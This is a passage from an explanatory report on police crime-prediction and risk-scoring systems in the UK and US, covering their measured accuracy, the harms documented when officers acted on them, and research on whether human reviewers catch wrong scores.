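Few police forces have released enough data for outsiders to calculate how often their scores are right. Avon and Somerset is an exception. In *Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn't be trusted*, Wilding and Burgess examined the force's records for Liberty Investigates and WIRED. Liberty Investigates' parent organization, Liberty, supports a man's legal action against the force, but many of the findings rest on the force's own figures.

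The force created at least 23 models that scored people on risks such as committing burglary, failing to appear in court, going missing or becoming a victim of domestic abuse. A separate tool, the Offender Management App, was designed to hold data on around 300,000 people. The models used records from the police and sometimes from councils and other public bodies. They did not use social media or sale listings, so their error rates cannot be used to estimate those of a tool like GOST.

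In response to records requests, the force released more than 36,000 performance scores for 13 models that it used between 2017 and 2024. The reporters gave them to Eticas, a company that audits algorithms. Eticas concluded that most of the models had low precision. The burglary model appeared to have a precision below 10% for more than three years, so fewer than one in ten of the people it flagged went on to offend. Eticas also found that the results of various models shifted sharply over time, which it considered unusual for well-governed models in use.

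The force replied that it had never deployed the burglary model. When asked why it had years of performance data for an unused model, a spokesperson said an automated audit had kept running on an old file that nobody had deleted. If that is true, no one acted on those flags, and the force was right to reject the model. The figures would then be evidence of how poor a crime forecast can be even with police records, rather than of how many people the force wrongly suspected.

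The app's results are better in one respect. According to Wilding and Burgess, one in four people its model flagged as likely offenders did not offend, and the model identified only one in three of those who did. Avon and Somerset Police's *Predictive Data Science Models*, the force's answer to a June 2025 request, gives matching figures for a model called "Offender", with a precision of 75.5% and a recall of 33.9%. That model's accuracy is 99.2%, which an officer could easily mistake for the chance that a flag is right.

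The higher precision may be partly due to a higher base rate, because reoffending of any kind is more common than burglary. A flag from this model gives an officer a better reason to look further than a flag from the burglary model does. The absence of a flag is only weak evidence that a person won't reoffend, since the model misses two out of three people who do.

There are reasons to doubt even these figures. For the "Offender" model, the force also reports a Matthews correlation coefficient, a single measure of how well predictions match outcomes, of 0.71. With a precision of 75.5% and a recall of 33.9%, the coefficient cannot exceed about 0.51, so the three numbers cannot describe the same set of results. For another model, which predicts violent reoffending by adults, the force reports a precision of 98.5% and a recall of 99.6%. Hardly any forecasts of human behaviour are that accurate.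 Information about the outcome in the test data could explain these results, but the force did not describe its tests. When the requester asked for data on true and false positives, the force said it records them only as model scores.

### The missing code and the ethics group

The police and Bristol City Council built two other models, which estimated children's risk of sexual and criminal exploitation, on the Think Family Database, which holds records on nearly half a million people. The first used data from the police, the council and other agencies, and its developers also had anonymized data from the charity Barnardo's on about 1,000 abused children. Absence from school and mental health concerns raised a child's score, and the second model included rent arrears and free school meals. Social workers used the scores to decide which children to help first, and police used them to look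 for potential abusers, according to The Bristol Cable's *Bristol data tools risked wrongly flagging victims and suspects* (2026).

Gary Davies, who led the project, told the reporters that the models mostly identified children whom social workers already knew. The non-profit Social Finance reviewed the models and traced a later decline in their quality to a change in the data. The police wanted one model for five council areas but could not get the other councils to share their records, so they continued with police data alone. Staff noticed that recent victims of sexual offences scored lower than burglars, and that children they expected to see were missing from the results. The council stopped using both models in 2023, after staff had called them "not fit for operational use".

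Social Finance wanted to test the two exploitation models itself but could not, because nobody could find their source code or the list of variables. Without the code, no one can recalculate a child's score or work out which children the models ranked wrongly. The code is missing only for these two models, not for the burglary model or the app.

Bristol City Council's *Insight Bristol* gives a more favourable account of the review, which also found that the database saved staff time and helped them offer families support sooner. Both accounts can be correct, because a database can help a social worker find a family's records even if the scores calculated from it are poor. The council says that analytics never replaced professional judgement. Davies likewise said that staff did not rely on the scores because they did not understand or value them, but the missing records make this hard to check.

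The force's safeguards were also weaker than its website suggested. According to the site, a data science ethics group reviews every product and project and advises whether to refer it to the force's ethics committee. A spokesperson told Wilding and Burgess that the group, which was supposed to identify ethical issues, had never met because "no model has been produced for which potential ethical issues have been identified".

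The force compared the average scores of white people and people of colour, and found no significant difference. Eticas objected that this does not test for discrimination. Two groups can have the same average score while one has far more innocent people above the threshold, so the force would have needed to compare false positives.

People in the system have difficulty finding out any of this. John Pegram, who leads a local police accountability group, asked in early 2024 how the force was using his data. It first refused to say, then confirmed that he was in the app after he had hired lawyers. It later told him that he had no risk score because nobody had linked him to an offence in the previous two years. In a separate case, the UK information regulator's decision *Chief Constable Avon & Somerset Constabulary* (ICO, 2025) found that the force had broken freedom of information law by not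 answering parts of a request about its reoffender model. The force has since told the reporters that it is looking for an independent party to review its models.

### Testing a social media score

It is unclear whether anyone has published a comparable validation of a risk score based on social media or marketplace data. Developers checked the Chicago software that detects aggressive tweets against annotators' opinions, not against evidence of who had committed a crime.

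A proper test would score people whose data was not used to build the system, drawn from the same kind of pool that the police intend to search. Investigators who had not seen the scores would then have to establish who was involved. They would also need to check a random sample of unflagged people to estimate how many offenders the system had missed. For a rare crime, that sample would have to be very large, because in the invented example of a million sellers, only about 1 in 20,000 unflagged sellers is guilty.

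## What happened when police acted on such scores?

Some American police forces acted on scores without waiting for such a test. In 2015, police in Fresno, California, began a free trial of Beware. Its vendor, Intrado, kept the scoring formula secret.

### Coloured warnings in Fresno

When an emergency call came in, Beware looked up the address, listed the people associated with it, and rated both the people and the address green, yellow or red. The local television station ABC30 tried the software at the start of the trial and reported that it also gave each person a number, called a risk index. Intrado combined the kind of commercial data that credit agencies hold, arrest records from police databases, and public social media posts. A post with the hashtag "#ShootThePolice" would raise the index. One Fresno woman's index went up because she had posted about her card game, which had "rage"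 in its title.

Police chief Jerry Dyer told ABC30 that officers would have to check what an index was based on before treating someone as a threat. A year later, he described a different arrangement in The Cullman Times' *The new way police are surveilling you* (2016), a syndicated Washington Post report. He said that control room operators used the scores to decide whose background to examine more closely, that officers on the street never saw the scores, and that no score triggered a particular response. If so, an officer could receive an operator's warning without knowing that a colour had prompted it or what had produced the colour.

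The police's best example was a call about a man threatening his former girlfriend. Beware rated him red, and the operator found a firearm conviction and gang associations. The police called a negotiator, the man surrendered, and he turned out to have a gun. The information was useful, but the conviction alone would have justified the same caution, and Beware only helped the operator find it faster.

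At a city council hearing in November 2015, councilman Clinton Olivier asked Dyer to look up his threat level. Beware rated Olivier green but his home yellow, possibly because of someone who used to live there. He objected that officers would treat anyone who came out of his house as "the yellow guy". Hess (2016) later reported in *Fresno PD Drops Color-Coded Threat Assessments* that Beware had labelled Olivier himself yellow, mistaking the home's rating for his. An officer hurrying to the address could easily make the same mistake.

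Writing for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Stanley (2016) argued in *Eight Problems With Police "Threat Scores"* that a wrong score could be deadly if it made an officer arrive frightened. An officer who then used unnecessary force could cite the score as evidence that the fear was reasonable. Dyer answered that officers already had to make split-second decisions with very little information, and that more information made everyone safer. None of the news reports from Fresno describes police hurting anyone because of a wrong colour. Stanley's argument therefore concerns a risk, though a serious one, since the woman with the card game could not have known that her index had risen.

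The police gave up the colours in early 2016. Sergeant Steve Casto, who ran the control room, told Hess that the feature "just wasn't worth any kind of challenge or a fight" because the police had got little value from it. In March, Dyer and Farmer (2016), in *Actions pertaining to the award of a sole source service contract*, asked the council for $132,000 over five years to keep a reduced version. Intrado had removed the scores, the colours and the social media posts, and an asterisk now marked anyone with a criminal record. The contract would end immediately if anyone switched the old features back on.

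The council rejected the contract by five votes to none. Government Technology's *Fresno Council Halts Purchase of Data Software Wanted by Police* quotes a pastor, Booker Lewis, who said residents still needed to understand "the back-end algorithms and variables". His concern was reasonable, because the police still wrote in their proposal that Beware used an algorithm to "search, sort and score records". Removing the colour from the screen did not make clear how the software chose which records an operator saw first.

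Fresno also lost a fast record search that it had found useful. Earlier that month, after a fatal stabbing, officers had used Beware to quickly find the suspect's car and phone number. Dyer told ABC30 that his staff could still find such details in other databases, but that it would take them an hour. The record search did not depend on a threat score.

In December 2016, Dyer and Carrasco tried again with *Award a sole source service contract in the amount of $132,000*. They proposed named user accounts, training, a log of every search, and outside audits. The council postponed the item.

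### Chicago's Strategic Subject List

Chicago's police used a list of people at risk from gun violence, and its first version contained no social media data. The list's score estimated a person's risk of being killed, not of killing someone. Researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology counted how often police had arrested the person together with someone who later became a homicide victim. They also counted indirect links, where the person and the victim had each been arrested with the same third person. More links meant a higher score, and recent links counted for more.

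Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions put into practice*, evaluated this version for the RAND Corporation, a research organization. In March 2013, the police put 426 people on the list. Each of the city's 22 districts was supposed to receive its 20 highest scorers, plus anyone at the top of the scale. But headquarters staff first reviewed the names using their own intelligence information and left some high scorers off.

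District commanders then had to decide what to do with the names, and headquarters gave them almost no guidance. In seven districts, officers went to find the people on the list, usually at home. In ten, officers were to make contact if they happened to see them, and the remaining five combined the two approaches. Only one district had a planned intervention, in which the commander or a deputy visited people with someone from a non-profit and told them they were in danger. At the police's regular performance meetings, more than two thirds of the presentations the researchers observed did not mention the list.

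Saunders and colleagues measured the list's effect on homicides using monthly totals from 2004 to 2014. After the list appeared, there were about four fewer homicides a month than expected from the earlier pattern. But when they repeated the calculation as if the list had started in each of the six previous months, they found an even larger drop every time. Homicides had already been falling, so the researchers could not attribute the drop to the list.

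They then compared the people on the list with 17,754 people who were not on it but had similar links to homicide victims. Most of this comparison group had much lower scores. The researchers gave more weight to those who most resembled the people on the list in age, arrests and other recorded characteristics, which reduced the group to the equivalent of about 273 people. The people on the list still had somewhat higher scores, so the researchers also adjusted for that difference.

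Over the following year, being on the list made no statistically significant difference to a person's chance of being shot or killed. The Center for Evidence-Based Crime Policy's *Individuals*, part of a collection that rates policing research, classifies the study as rigorous and its result as "No evidence of effect". The list did lead to more contact with the police. People on it were about 50% more likely than the comparison group to have at least one contact that officers recorded on a card.

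People on the list were also 2.88 times as likely as the matched group to be arrested for a shooting. That estimate is based on only 14 people arrested, nine from the list and five from the matched group. The additional contact did not explain the difference. The police suggested that detectives had searched the list for suspects after shootings, although it was a list of people who might be killed.

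Saunders and colleagues found little sign that the list had provoked more shootings. They thought it might have helped the police identify more of the people responsible. Detectives could also have suspected some people mainly because their names were on the list. Because the study counted arrests rather than convictions, it cannot separate these two explanations. Headquarters staff may also have picked people they already had intelligence about, in which case some of the nine might have been arrested without any list.

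The list was also poor at its original task. Of the 405 people killed in Chicago during the year, three were on it. That means 0.7% of the people listed were killed, a far higher rate than among Chicagoans in general. The developers later said that 29% of the top 400 people in an improved version were involved in gun violence within 18 months, but Saunders and colleagues did not test that version.

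### What Chicago's inspector general found

After the pilot, the program grew to include scores for 399,412 people by July 2018, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020). Later versions estimated a person's chance of being a victim or an offender in a shooting. They used the person's age at the latest arrest, arrests for violence and weapons, and incidents in which the person had been shot or assaulted. One version added drug arrests and gang affiliation.

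The model was meant to predict shootings. It scored everyone arrested within a four-year period, even for a minor, non-violent offence such as speeding. It did not score people who had been shot but never arrested, because the police had no identification number for victims.

The Chicago Office of Inspector General judged the scores too unreliable for operational use. Nobody updated them between August 2016 and January 2019. Some files listed criminal activity after the person's date of death, or more weapons incidents in a four-year period than in the ten-year period that included it. Such errors affected only a small percentage of people, but the outdated scores affected everyone whose circumstances had changed. The model also counted arrests that ended without charges or in an acquittal, so a person's score could be higher because of an offence they were never convicted of.

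Officers misunderstood the scores. In the police's own data, about 16% of the people with a score were confirmed gang members. One district commander estimated the share at 95%, and an intelligence officer thought it was 100%. The only training material for commanders described an older version of the score, and two commanders told the inspectors that they knew of no formal training.

The scores spread to people with no part in the prevention work. All sworn officers could look them up, whatever their job, and nobody monitored how officers used them. From March 2015, officers wrote scores into arrest reports. The county sheriff received scores under a data-sharing agreement, prosecutors received some with case records, and briefings to the mayor's office sometimes mentioned whether a victim or offender had a score. Senior police staff wrongly told the inspectors that no outside agency had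 access.

Some of these uses could affect a person's punishment. District commanders could count a high score as one of ten possible criteria for a program that sought tougher prosecution of repeat offenders. A high score could also lead to a "custom notification", which was meant to connect a person at risk with social services. According to the department's order, someone who had received one could face harsher charges after a later arrest, even if no earlier arrest had led to a conviction.

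The police ended the program on 1 November 2019, a month after its federal funding ran out. They had received $3.8 million in grants but had no plan for keeping the models running, and in August they still had not obtained the algorithm from the institute that developed it. Neither the police nor RAND had evaluated the second to fifth versions. Among other things, the inspectors advised other forces to give access only to people who need a score for their work, and to treat an arrest differently from a conviction.

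### Home visits in Pasco County

The sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, gave its deputies much clearer instructions than Chicago police gave their officers, and the consequences for families were worse. The main account is the Tampa Bay Times investigation *Targeted*, which is based on internal documents, dispatch logs, body-camera video and interviews.

A computer scored people on their criminal records every three months. People got points for each arrest, including those where prosecutors dropped the charges, and for merely being a suspect. According to the office's manual, a score would rise further if a person appeared in at least five police reports, even as a witness or victim. Analysts then reviewed the names by hand and chose about 100 "prolific offenders". With senior officers, they also picked "Top 5" offenders, whom they believed to be important in criminal networks.

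The program therefore included human review before anyone acted on a score. But the manual gave no criteria for choosing the Top 5, and the analysts decided whom to put under pressure without having to decide whether there was evidence of a new crime. They also read Facebook pages and bank statements to help deputies with investigations, although the published description of the score mentions only police and court records.

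Deputies had to visit the people on the list repeatedly. According to the manual, the strategy would have no effect if an offender "does not feel the pressure". Former supervisors said that the office wanted to know how many checks each squad had made, and that deputies who made too few could lose special assignments. Deputies made more than 12,500 checks in about five years. The program affected almost 1,000 people, at least one in ten of them under 18.

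A 15-year-old boy became a target almost a year after his arrest for stealing motorized bicycles from carports. He already had a juvenile probation officer, yet deputies went to his home at least 21 times in about five months. They also looked for him at a friend's house, his gym and the car dealership where his mother worked. Deputies acknowledged more than once that he was staying out of trouble, but said they had to keep checking because he was on the list. The sheriff's office said he was in a gang, which he and his mother denied.

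Some visits led to searches, fines or arrests. When one of the boy's sisters would not let deputies in, a deputy threatened her with a citation for missing house numbers, and she eventually allowed a search. Royce Rodgers, a former corporal, said his team measured the grass outside the homes of people who would not cooperate. On another visit, deputies saw a teenager smoking in a target's house. When the boys would not come out, the deputies arrested the target's father, Robert Jones, for contributing to the delinquency of a minor. Prosecutors dropped the charges, but deputies arrested him twice more within about three months.

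Rodgers and another former supervisor who described the program were suing the sheriff's office over their departures, so they had a reason to make it look bad. However, the dispatch logs and videos support much of what they said about the visits. The Institute for Justice (2025), a law firm that represented targeted families, quotes an email in which a deputy wrote that the aim was to "get them to move away or go to prison". But of the 21 families the Tampa Bay Times interviewed, two had teenagers in trouble and appreciated the deputies' help, and a father in a third family was not bothered.

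The sheriff's office said that objective data reduced bias and that burglaries, thefts and car thefts had fallen since 2011. The newspaper found a similar fall in the seven largest police jurisdictions nearby, while violent crime rose only in Pasco. This comparison removes the office's main evidence that the visits reduced property crime, though it does not prove that they had no effect. The newspaper found no sign that the program disproportionately targeted people by race in the overwhelmingly white county.

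Four residents, including Jones, sued in 2021. The court found that the written policies were not unconstitutional on their face, but it left for trial whether the deputies had violated the residents' rights in practice. The parties settled in December 2024, just before the trial. Under the *Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024), the residents received $105,000, and the sheriff confirmed that he had ended the program and would not start a similar one.

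The two sides described the result differently. In *Case Closed*, Wilson (2024) wrote for the Institute for Justice that the sheriff had admitted violating the constitution. The sheriff's office responded that it would "never apologize for keeping our community safe", according to FOX 13 News' *Pasco Sheriff’s Office settles lawsuit over controversial data-driven policing program*. The agreement partly supports each side. It states that the visits, some of them at night, interfered with family life and went beyond what the law allows any visitor who knocks on a door, but also that the sheriff denies liability. The court kept the power to enforce the agreement, including the sheriff's promise to end the program.

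Outsiders struggled to get information about the program while it ran. A Florida appeals court ruled that the sheriff's office had broken public records law by withholding documents about it, according to Southern Legal Counsel, which brought the case for a Muslim civil rights group.

### Cybercheck

In Chicago and Pasco, the scores influenced whom police watched, but prosecutors wanted to use Cybercheck's output as evidence in criminal trials. The company said the software's reports used open-source data to place a suspect at or near a crime scene. It claimed an accuracy above 90%, and one court put the number of cases at nearly 8,000.

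As with the seller score, such a figure would not mean a 90% chance that a particular suspect was there. To check the figure, someone would have to run the software on people whose location at a given time is known from other evidence, including people who were nowhere near the scene.

In Akron, Ohio, two Cybercheck reports gave different dates for a suspect's presence at the scene of a shooting. The cause could have been a typing error, but a defence lawyer cannot tell a typing error from a faulty method without access to the underlying data.

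Prosecutors withdrew Cybercheck evidence in some cases, and judges excluded it in others. The company responded to criticism by saying that police verify its output. That defence would be reasonable if detectives treated each report as an investigative lead, which justifies further inquiry but not an arrest or search. They could then look for camera footage or phone records that placed the suspect at the scene, and the prosecutor could use whatever they found instead of the report. If they found nothing, the report would be the only evidence of the suspect's location, and it would be unverified.

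The withdrawals and exclusions show that courts can stop a weak report before a jury relies on it. But by then the suspect may have spent months in jail. A trial judge also has no occasion to examine a report that police used to choose a suspect but never offered as evidence.

### Border Patrol units and traffic stops

The Border Patrol's financial analysis units, which 404 Media described in September 2026, are harder to assess because their part in a stop can remain hidden, as it did when police stopped Olson, the driver with the obstructed licence plate. The analysts pick the driver, but local police make the stop, and the officer may know only that a federal agency is interested. If an analyst has mistaken cash deposits from a market stall for drug money, the officer cannot correct the mistake without seeing the deposits, and the driver cannot explain them if nobody mentions them.

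It also makes the method difficult to evaluate. If local police record the licence plate as the only reason for a stop, nobody can later count from their records how many selected drivers had done nothing wrong. The units could keep that count, but only if they recorded every stop they requested, including those where officers found nothing.

Police have legitimate reasons for some secrecy. A smuggler who learned which transactions attract attention could avoid them, and telling a driver the real reason for a stop could expose a wider investigation. These reasons apply less strongly to an auditor or judge who examines the analysis afterwards, in private if necessary. Whether the analysis was sound is a separate question from when police may legally stop a driver for one reason while acting on another.

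### From lead to action

The five outputs had different intended purposes, but police came to treat most of them more as a reason to act than those purposes suggested.

| Output | Original or stated purpose | How far it went | What stopped or limited it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beware's colours | Help operators find relevant background | Warnings that could shape how officers approached a home | Public criticism and a council vote |
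| Chicago's scores | Direct prevention towards people at risk | A source of suspects and a possible factor in tougher prosecution | The police ended the program after its funding ran out |
| Pasco's list | Prevent crime by people judged likely to offend | Repeated visits, and some searches, fines and arrests | A lawsuit, settled in 2024 |
| Cybercheck's reports | Help detectives investigate | Evidence that prosecutors wanted to use in court | Prosecutors' withdrawals and judges' exclusions |
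| Border Patrol's financial analysis | Select people for closer attention | Traffic stops by local police | No effective check is apparent in the reported stops |

In both Chicago and Pasco, staff reviewed names before officers acted, but this did not prevent the later problems. In Chicago, detectives later used the list for a purpose the reviewers had not been asked to consider. In Pasco, the analysts' choice of a name led to months of visits, and a deputy who found that a boy was behaving well had no evident way to end them. A new review before each more serious step might have caught more of these cases than a single review at the start.

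The scores also became harder to correct as they spread beyond the people who understood them. Fresno could remove the colours from one control room within weeks, but Chicago's scores were in arrest reports that other agencies held, so they remained after the program ended. The inspector general recommended that the police remove old scores from their databases, tell commanders the program was over and make sure outside agencies no longer had access.

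These cases became public because something went wrong or someone objected, so they may make such systems look worse than they usually are. An officer who reads a score, finds nothing to support it and closes the file leaves little for a reporter or court to examine. Avon and Somerset is a partial exception, since staff objected to the scores for children and the council stopped using them. In Fresno, Pasco and the Cybercheck cases, the recorded checks came from council members, residents' lawyers, prosecutors and judges, most of whom became involved only after police had started using the output.

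## Do human reviewers catch wrong scores?

Agencies that use scoring software usually say that a person makes the decision. Human review protects people only if the reviewer is more likely to reject wrong scores than right ones. An officer who accepts every score or rejects scores at random does not provide that protection.

Researchers worry mostly about automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output despite available evidence that it is wrong. It can lead an officer to act on a mistaken flag, or to overlook a suspicious person because the system did not flag them. Reviewers may also show selective adherence, which means following the output mainly when it agrees with what they already believe. An officer who expects thieves to live in Daniel Reed's district might accept the flag on Reed but question the same flag on someone from a richer district. Bruijnes, Grimmelikhuijsen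 and Robeer (2025), in *Explainable AI Is No Silver Bullet*, describe the goal as appropriate reliance, which avoids both stubborn rejection and complacent acceptance.

When most flags are wrong, even a very good reviewer can leave a list made up mostly of honest people. In the invented example of a million sellers, 450 of the 10,445 flagged sellers were thieves. Suppose an officer cleared 80% of the flagged honest sellers and only 10% of the thieves. The remaining list would contain 405 thieves and 1,999 honest sellers, so precision would rise from 4.3% to about 17%.

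### Dutch officers and civil servants

*Just like I thought* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen) reports a 2021 online experiment with 124 Dutch street-level officers. Each officer read up to three scenarios, about a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing, and chose between two places to cut off the fleeing offender. A mock AI system recommended one of the two. The researchers knew from interviews with police which place officers were likely to favour. In the robbery, it was the one near the motorway, because such robbers usually escape in fast cars. The researchers randomly varied whether the AI recommended the place they expected officers to favour and whether it gave a short reason.

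On a scale from 1 to 7, officers' average trust was about 5.25 when the recommendation matched their expectations. When it did not match, their average trust was 4.73 without an explanation and 4.98 with one. The match had a statistically significant effect on trust, but the explanation did not. Officers who trusted a recommendation more were somewhat more likely to follow it.

Selten and colleagues conclude that officers do not trust AI blindly but follow it when it confirms what they already think. The evidence for the first claim is weaker. Officers' trust stayed above the midpoint of the scale even when the advice surprised them. Neither place they could choose was the correct answer, so the experiment cannot show whether officers caught mistakes. The researchers also left a group that received no AI advice out of the analysis, so we cannot tell how often the advice changed an officer's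 choice.

Distrusting surprising advice helps officers catch surprising errors, but not errors that match their own mistaken beliefs, and it could lead them to dismiss a correct flag on an unlikely suspect. This is a problem for police forces that buy such software to learn something new. Veale, Van Kleek and Binns (2018), in *Fairness and Accountability Design Needs for Algorithmic Support*, interviewed 27 people who worked on machine learning for public bodies in five countries. One had built a knife-crime risk score for gang members, and the police had asked him whether it could tell them things they did not already know. The Dutch evidence suggests that officers would trust those results least.

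Selten and colleagues built on three Dutch experiments by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc. Participants had to judge teachers and received a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. Some believed the prediction came from an algorithm, others that it came from a human expert. They followed the algorithm no more than the expert, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc interpret as a lack of automation bias. However, this comparison only tests whether people defer more to machines than to other people, so officers could still act on a wrong score if they trust it as much as a colleague's tip.

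The second experiment, with 904 participants, also found selective adherence. People were more likely to follow a prediction that a teacher would perform poorly when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. The third experiment repeated the test with 1,345 civil servants and did not find this pattern. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, partly by using a discriminatory risk model. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the experiment did not include civil servants who had never heard of the scandal.

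In an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, about 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one that was fair. A reviewer who sees one applicant at a time may have no way to notice that a system rates women lower. Similarly, a police officer who receives one flag at a time may have no way to notice that a system scores one dialect higher than another.

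### What an acceptance rate can show

When a woman in Spain reports violence by a partner or former partner, a police officer answers a standard set of questions about the case, and software called VioGén calculates how likely further violence is. The resulting risk level helps determine how much protection she gets. Officers may raise the level if they think it is too low, but Eticas reported in 2022 that they kept the calculated level in about 95% of cases.

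That agreement looks like automation bias, but the percentage alone cannot prove it. If the software sets the level too low in 5 of every 100 cases, officers who change five levels might be correcting all five mistakes or changing five levels that were already right. Officers also supply the answers the software uses to calculate the level, so some of the agreement may reflect their own view of the case.

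Partners have killed women whom VioGén had rated at low risk, so officers have missed some errors. Calculating how many they catch would require comparing the levels that officers changed with the levels they should have changed. Officers' power to raise a level protects only against underestimates. An underestimate is the more serious mistake for a woman in danger, but someone like Reed is at risk from a score that is too high.

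### The case against relying on reviewers

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) argues that lawmakers have relied on reviewers without checking whether they can do the job. He examined 41 documents, including 23 laws or bills, that require or recommend human oversight of government algorithms. He uses "oversight" to mean a person's judgement about an individual output, such as an officer's decision about one flag. Many of these policies let an agency use a risky algorithm as long as a person has the final say.

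Green reads the vast majority of research as suggesting that people cannot reliably do what these policies require of them. He argues that the policies can even make things worse, because an agency can justify buying a poor tool by promising that its staff will correct the mistakes, and the agency and the vendor can then blame the staff when they fail to. The company behind Cybercheck similarly answered criticism by pointing out that police verify its output.

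Green wants an agency to explain in writing, before it uses an algorithm, why the algorithm suits the decision. The agency would also have to provide evidence that its staff can oversee the algorithm and that it improves their decisions. It would then publish this justification and wait for public review and approval. If the algorithm violated fundamental rights or was untrustworthy, the agency could not use it even with a human reviewer. Green does not want to remove people from these decisions or ban government algorithms altogether.

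A law that relies on human reviewers is a mistake if they fail almost everywhere. But if they succeed under conditions that an agency can create, the law could require those conditions.

### When the scores were wrong in Allegheny County

Some of the best evidence that reviewers can catch wrong scores comes from a tool in Green's survey. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child-welfare workers answer calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide which to investigate. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given them a score from 1 to 20, based on public records about the family. If the score for the predicted risk that a child will be removed from the home reaches 18, a worker needs a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation.

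For a time, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the tool calculated some scores from false information. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later worked out the correct scores and compared them with what the workers saw and did. They could therefore study real errors that would have been unethical to introduce on purpose.

The workers' decisions matched the correct scores more closely than the displayed ones. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of the cases whose scores were too low, compared with around 30% of the others. They seem to have chosen well, since more than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the others in that range. Even when the displayed removal risk was more than 12 points too low, workers investigated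 high-risk cases about as often as when the high score was displayed.

The workers were less successful at catching scores that were too high, the error that matters more for someone police wrongly suspect. A clear difference appeared only among the highest scores. Workers investigated 66% of all cases that the tool marked as needing a supervisor's approval to close, and 57% of those it marked by mistake. In the invented example of a million sellers, a reviewer who let through 66% of correct flags and 57% of wrong ones would raise precision from 4.3% to only about 5%. The comparison is rough, because many of the faulty scores were only slightly wrong and some of those families may have needed an investigation anyway.

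The workers could correct the tool because they had information it lacked. They had heard the caller, who might have described something not in any record. They could also read the county's records directly, which still showed a parent's history correctly even if the tool had counted it as zero. They had time to look, and most had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. An officer who sees only a score of 72 and the listings behind it has none of these advantages.

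De-Arteaga and colleagues could not test which of these conditions mattered most. They ask whether workers who start after a tool is introduced will learn to interpret the records as well as those who have worked without it. A police force could have the same problem a few years after buying a scoring system, when many of its analysts have never chosen a case without one.

Green's proposal is compatible with the Allegheny findings, because he asks agencies for evidence that their form of oversight works and the county now has some for its hotline. But a police force could not use the same study to justify a social media score, because its officers would have different information and would worry about different mistakes. Child-welfare workers probably fear missing a child in danger, which may be why they were better at noticing scores that were too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study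 of Maryland judges who received miscalculated sentencing recommendations. The judges tended to discount recommendations that were too high, and were more likely to go along with ones that were too low for violent offences.

### Judges who override the algorithm

Courts have used risk scores for longer than police have used social media scores, and researchers can compare a judge's decision with what the defendant did after release. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review this research, most of it from the United States. They find that the scores have had modest effects at most. Judges often override the scores, and the evidence does not suggest that judges rely on them too much.

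The strongest study discussed is a field experiment with 1,891 cases. In some of them, judges saw the Public Safety Assessment, which estimates whether a defendant will miss court or commit another offence. Judges followed its recommendation in 70% of those cases, though they might have made many of the same decisions without it. They made neither more nor fewer mistakes about who would reoffend than they did without the assessment.

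This is evidence against the fear that people will defer to any score they are shown. It does not show that judges recognize wrong scores, because a judge who ignores most recommendations also ignores correct ones.

Overriding a score can also introduce bias. In Virginia, judges' departures from a sentencing algorithm were associated with longer sentences for Black defendants and shorter ones for some other groups. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi say this suggests bias against people outside the judge's own group. A score fairer than the judge would not have prevented this, because the judge could override the score.

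Some judges improve on the algorithm. In a study of 62 judges, those who outperformed it were less likely to release defendants when the file described aggravating circumstances or a violent charge against an adult. The judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail people with an address in another state, which did little to predict whether they would reoffend or miss court. Both groups used information the algorithm lacked, but it helped only the first group. An officer who overrides a score because of a suspect's manner or neighbourhood might do no better than the second group.

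### "Investigative lead only" in practice

Face recognition is the closest real test of the rule that officers should treat a computer's output only as an investigative lead. The software compares a picture of a suspect with a database of photographs and returns the people who look most like them. Many American police forces apply the rule to these matches, but several have still arrested the wrong person.

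In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. Software had matched a blurry image from the shop's security video to his old driving licence photograph. The match report warned that the match was only a lead and not sufficient grounds for an arrest. Investigators then showed the photograph in a line-up to a security contractor, who picked Williams. She had watched the video but had not witnessed the theft in person. Nobody checked where Williams had been at the time of the theft before police arrested him and held him for about 30 hours.

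The line-up formally met the rule's requirement for further evidence, but it added very little to the software's match. The software had searched a large database for a face that resembled the thief's, so someone who compares that face with the same video will probably see the resemblance too, whether or not the man is guilty. Similarly, rereading a cheap listing adds very little after the software has flagged the seller for low prices.

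Eyewitnesses can make the same mistake. In February 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking after a face recognition match and after the victim picked an old photograph of her from a line-up. Woodruff was eight months pregnant, but nobody had described the woman as pregnant. In New York in 2025, police arrested Trevis Williams after a witness identified him from a line-up that also followed a face recognition match. He was about eight inches taller than the man the victim had described, and his phone's location data placed him miles away. In each case, comparing the suspect with the description should have raised doubts before the arrest.

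Police sometimes also leave the match out of the warrant application. Police in Louisiana obtained a warrant for Randal Reid, who lived in Georgia, by telling a judge that a "credible source" had identified him, without mentioning face recognition. Reid said he had never been to Louisiana, but he spent almost a week in jail in 2022. The judge had no reason to ask how reliable the software was, because the application seemed to describe a human witness.

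We cannot estimate from these cases how often investigators catch a wrong match, because successful checks rarely become public. Correct matches have also helped solve serious crimes. The arrests show that a clear written warning can fail even when investigators have seen it.

A risk score would be harder to review than a face match in one important respect. A detective can compare two photographs and see that the noses differ, but can't tell from Reed's face or his listing whether 72 is the right score. But a match points to one person for one crime, and a line-up seems to confirm it. Investigators might be less tempted to trust a score that only shows that Reed resembles past thieves.

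### What makes review better or worse

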